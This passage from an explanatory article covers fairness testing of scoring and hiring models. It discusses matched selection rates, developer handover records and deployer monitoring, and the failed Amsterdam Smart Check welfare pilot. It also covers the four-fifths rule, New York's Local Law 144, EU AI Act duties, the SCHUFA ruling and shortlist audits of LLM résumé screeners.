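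In one study, researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from recent US census surveys, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. In every test, the single most accurate model, with a separate cut-off for each group, matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model was trained with a fairness method. Such methods may sometimes improve the scores. The result could also be luck, because the most accurate models all used gradient boosting, and five sixths of the study's gradient-boosting models involved a fairness method.

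The study is strong evidence that a good position on the usual plot isn't enough to justify a complicated method. But it doesn't hold the selection rate fixed, because each point on the curve uses whichever number of selections gives the highest accuracy. Matching on accuracy as well wouldn't fix this, as the FRAME comparison showed.

With the invented lender's original scores, the most accurate rule that satisfies equalised odds approves 640 people and is 72.2% accurate. If the lender has money for only 480 loans, the best such rule is 69.2% accurate. Someone who matched the rules only on fairness would reject the second as three percentage points less accurate, although the lender can't afford the first.

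Matching on both would be easy because Cruz and Hardt find their cut-offs by linear programming. The overall selection rate is a linear function of the true and false positive rates, so setting it equal to the deployer's capacity adds only one constraint. Their main result would probably still hold, because group cut-offs on nearly optimal scores should also be nearly optimal at a fixed capacity, but they didn't test this.

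## Testing a model before and after it is handed over

Comparing models at matched selection rates helps an organisation choose a method, but the organisation still has to find out how a particular model will behave with its own applicants. Often another company built that model. The developer and the deployer both need to run tests, because each has information the other lacks.

### The developer's record

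For an unadjusted model, the developer can hand over the performance and group data that Scantamburlo and colleagues ask for. An adjusted model needs a longer record, because the deployer also has to know what the adjustment did. Take the developer who reached parity at a cut-off of 0.6 by raising group B's scores of 0.5 to 0.65. The record for that model would look like this:

| What to record | Entry for this model | Failure it would reveal |
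|---|---|---|
| Overall selection rate before and after | 48% and 60% at a cut-off of 0.6 | The deployer can't fund 120 more loans |
| Group selection rates before and after | Group A 60% and 60%, group B 30% and 60% | Levelling down (group A's rate would fall and group B's wouldn't rise) |
| Gap at each cut-off tested | None from 0.5 to just under 0.65, 30 points at 0.66, 20 points at 0.4 and 0.8 | Parity that holds only near the developer's cut-off |
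| Test population | 600 people in group A with a base rate of 62%, 400 in group B with 46% | Applicants who differ from the people in the test |
| Repayment at each score, by group | Half of the people in group B with a score of 0.65 repay | Loans that look profitable but lose money |
| Changes to the scores | Group B's scores of 0.5 raised to 0.65 | A second adjustment on top of the first |

The last failure is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer had instead added 0.2 to every score in group B, and the deployer, unaware of this, set its own parity cut-offs of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The deployer would then approve 60% of group A and 80% of group B, and make 680 loans instead of 600.

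### The deployer's tests

The deployer can run the most useful test before it knows any outcomes. It scores a recent batch of its own applicants and counts how many people in each group its own rule would select, at every cut-off or number of places it might use. This would show whether the rule selects more people than the deployer can handle, and whether there is a gap between the groups' selection rates that the developer's test missed. If there are more people on the list than places, the deployer should count only those who get a place. The Ontario college would have needed to do this, because its advisers couldn't contact everyone on the list.

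Testing calibration takes longer. The deployer checks whether people with a given score in each group repay as often as the developer recorded. But a lender only learns the outcomes of the people it approves, so it can't tell whether it is refusing good applicants. It can check by approving a few people below the cut-off at random. Lending to 20 people with a score of 0.5 would cost the invented lender about 200 on average, compared with a total profit of 8,000, but 20 loans give only a very rough estimate of the repayment rate.

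After launch, the deployer should keep track of several things:

- **The number of people selected, overall and by group.** A change can mean that the lender will run out of money or that parity no longer holds.
- **The share of applicants at each score.** This reveals a change in who applies long before anyone repays or defaults.
- **Outcomes by score and group.** These reveal scores that have stopped matching the real repayment rates.
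- **Decisions in which staff overrule the model.** Staff can create or remove a gap that the model's output doesn't show.
- **Updates to the model.** A new version can undo a result that the deployer tested on the old one.

Updates matter especially for employers that screen résumés with language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 of these models with pairs of résumés, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model. The direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. An employer that corrected for the old bias and then switched to a newer model could therefore make the new bias worse.

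Deployers with few applicants take longer to notice a problem. If the lender gets 1,000 applications a year and its underlying approval rate is 60% for each group, chance will often produce a gap of 10 percentage points in a month. A monthly gap would have to exceed about 21 points to be statistically significant, while 6 points would be enough over a full year. Deployers also need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Bommasani and colleagues report that each employer decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic data, and that 52% of applicants had no recorded gender.

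### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built and used its own model, so no information could be lost between two companies. The model passed the city's fairness test but failed in use.

The city meant to use Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Selection burdens applicants, because investigators can demand their bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and wrote tests for it, and the city ran them on its own data.

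Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of them gender or nationality, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

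The city decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Like demographic parity, this criterion doesn't determine how many people the model flags, and a model that flagged nobody would satisfy it.

The first model did not. Lighthouse gives these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
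|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Flagged among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers' errors instead affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

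The figures in the table also imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data were worth investigating. That is close to the mix in the training data, so the shares flagged are a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among people worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and people without children, which the city hadn't examined. In internal tests, the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

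The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. (Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August, and the city to April to July.) The model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse's written account doesn't give the total number of people flagged after the reweighting or in the pilot.

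Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was so low that it flagged too many people, which is unsurprising given how common positive cases were in the training data. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off. But Lighthouse treats the reversed bias as a separate problem and doesn't claim to know its cause.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. If women and men each submitted half of the 1,600 applications, a 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged more than about 18% of men. Chance may explain less of the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, since Lighthouse calls that gap substantial.

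Several of the checks above would have helped. Comparing the training data with ordinary applications would have warned the city that 0.56 might flag too many people, and counting flags on recent applications would have shown how many. Testing more groups would have revealed the problem for parents. The reversed bias might have appeared only in live use, so the pilot was worth running. According to Lighthouse, however, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. (The Pulitzer Center's account differs and has a human reviewing each application as well.)

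In November 2023, the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, although the project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in autumn 2024. The city went back to the caseworkers' process, which it had found to be biased in its own analysis.

The city's public record omits these results. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and as treating groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. A deployer that read only this entry could conclude that the reweighting had worked. Lighthouse also found that the city couldn't fully reproduce its earlier results, partly because it could no longer recreate the split between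 training and test data. A handover record should therefore include the exact test data and model version.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's scoring rate

US employers and vendors often test hiring tools with the 80% rule that pymetrics used, also called the four-fifths rule. A ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues test significance with

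$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the selection rate for both groups together. A difference is significant if $z$ is at least 1.96 in either direction.

Unlike the ratio, the significance test depends on the overall selection rate. With the invented lender's 600 and 400 applicants, selection rates of 60% and 30% give a $z$ of 9.3. Rates of 2% and 1% have the same ratio of 0.5 but give a $z$ of only 1.2, which is not statistically significant. An adjustment that makes a tool select far fewer people can therefore make a disparity harder to detect without changing the ratio between the groups.

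The test should cover each position separately, as US guidelines specify. At pymetrics, 3% of sales positions and 17% of computing and mathematics positions had a significant disparity against Black applicants. These shares are corrected for testing hundreds of positions at once. Without the correction, the share across all positions would be 17.6% instead of 10.6%.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools no more than a year before their use, and employers must publish information about the results. For tools that give scores, auditors must calculate each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median for all applicants, and divide it by the highest group's rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole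 decision process.

The scoring rate is in effect the selection rate of an employer that takes about the top half of its applicants, which few employers do. Suppose the invented lender's model were a hiring tool. After the developer changes group B's 0.5 scores to 0.65, the median score is 0.65, and 60% of group A and 30% of group B score above it. The ratio of scoring rates in the audit would be 0.5, although an employer with a cut-off of 0.6 would select both groups at the same rate.

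The audit can also miss a real gap. If the developer instead raised group B's 0.7 scores to 0.8 and its 0.5 scores to 0.7, the median would be 0.7 and 30% of each group would score above it, giving a ratio of 1. But an employer with a cut-off of 0.86 would select 30% of group A and 10% of group B, a ratio of 0.33.

In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) criticise the scoring rate for ignoring differences elsewhere in the score distributions. They make the same objection to the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules, and show with data from a real recruitment tool that both measures can underestimate bias. A measure of the whole distribution, such as the average gap across cut-offs, would detect more of these differences. An employer that knows its cut-off would still learn more from the selection rates at that cut-off.

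Uncertainty in a ratio can also leave it unclear whether a model passed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports a race ratio of 0.774 ± 0.071 for the language model GPT-4o, a range that includes the limit of 0.8.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), written from an auditor's perspective, points out that even if an audit under the New York law finds a ratio below 0.8, a clear failure, no one has to act on it.

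### European duties and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. It gives separate duties to providers, who are usually the developers, and to deployers.

Providers must examine their training and test data for bias, document how they tested the system, and give deployers instructions that include its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

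The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. If that postponement is in force, a developer that delivers a hiring or credit model today doesn't have to meet them yet.

The duties would help deployers obtain much of the handover record, but the Act doesn't specifically require selection rates at the deployer's cut-off. Accuracy by group is a poor substitute for those rates. With a cut-off of 0.6, the invented lender's model is 74% accurate for group A and 70% for group B. After the developer changes group B's 0.5 scores to 0.65, the lender makes 120 more loans and the 30-point gap in selection rates disappears, but both accuracy figures stay the same.

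EU data protection law can also make a developer responsible for what deployers do with its scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the details, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

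In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The law generally prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lack protection, because the lender often can't explain a score that another company calculated.

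Scantamburlo and colleagues place the final responsibility for fair decisions on the deployer. The ruling means a developer can't always rely on this division of roles. The same reasoning could apply to hiring tools, since employers often reject applicants without looking at them if a tool doesn't recommend them. But the ruling protects individuals and doesn't require anyone to compare groups. A loan applicant might learn how an agency calculated their score without finding out that the lender approves twice as many people from another group.

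### Audits with a fixed shortlist

Recruiters often look at a fixed number of candidates, so an audit should test who reaches the shortlist. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, tested a shortlist of 10 out of 100 candidates in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They used language models to write 100 neutral résumés for each of five jobs. They then made nine versions of each résumé, changing details such as gender, age, place of residence, languages and disability, though the qualifications were supposed to stay the same. A separate model ranked the candidates by how well they matched the job.

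The audit deliberately included some unqualified candidates, which lets it detect a system that promotes unqualified people with a particular identity, as well as one that demotes qualified people. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend setting the pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to make the system pass.

Across the nine versions, 84% to 92% of the original shortlist remained in the top 10. Yashwant and colleagues call this share an impact ratio and compare it with the four-fifths limit, so every version passes. But the audit ranked each version separately. Résumés of older women with a disability, for example, were compared only with other résumés of older women with a disability. If the model had lowered all their scores by the same amount, their order wouldn't have changed, and the audit would have reported a ratio of 1. In a real pool with other applicants,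 perhaps none of them would have reached the shortlist.

Each version had its own shortlist of 10, so the selection rate was 10% for every version by design. The audit therefore measures whether personal details change how candidates are ranked, not whether groups are selected at equal rates. A better test would change one candidate's details at a time, leave the other 99 résumés neutral and check whether that candidate stays in the top 10. An employer could also rank a realistic mix of applicants and compare the groups' selection rates.

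The average scores do allow a comparison between versions. They changed by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, always in favour of the altered résumés. Even a change this small could affect a shortlist if the candidates around tenth place have very close scores.

The audit's overall risk score is less informative. It combines 90 results, counting a failure three times as much as a borderline result, and was 1.5%, or "low risk". If all nine versions had failed the impact ratio and passed everything else, the score would have been 10%, still "low risk". Yashwant and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method, not an assessment of a real hiring system.

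*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested language models that score candidates from 0 to 100 and decide whether to shortlist them. It found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and either the score or the decision, although some individual scores changed sharply when a name was added. It recommends testing the model and the decision rule together for each job, because a model can behave differently with another rule or job.

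Even a good shortlist test covers only one stage of hiring, and recruiters can still treat shortlisted candidates unequally. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, uses five years of real decisions to compare groups throughout recruitment and over time.
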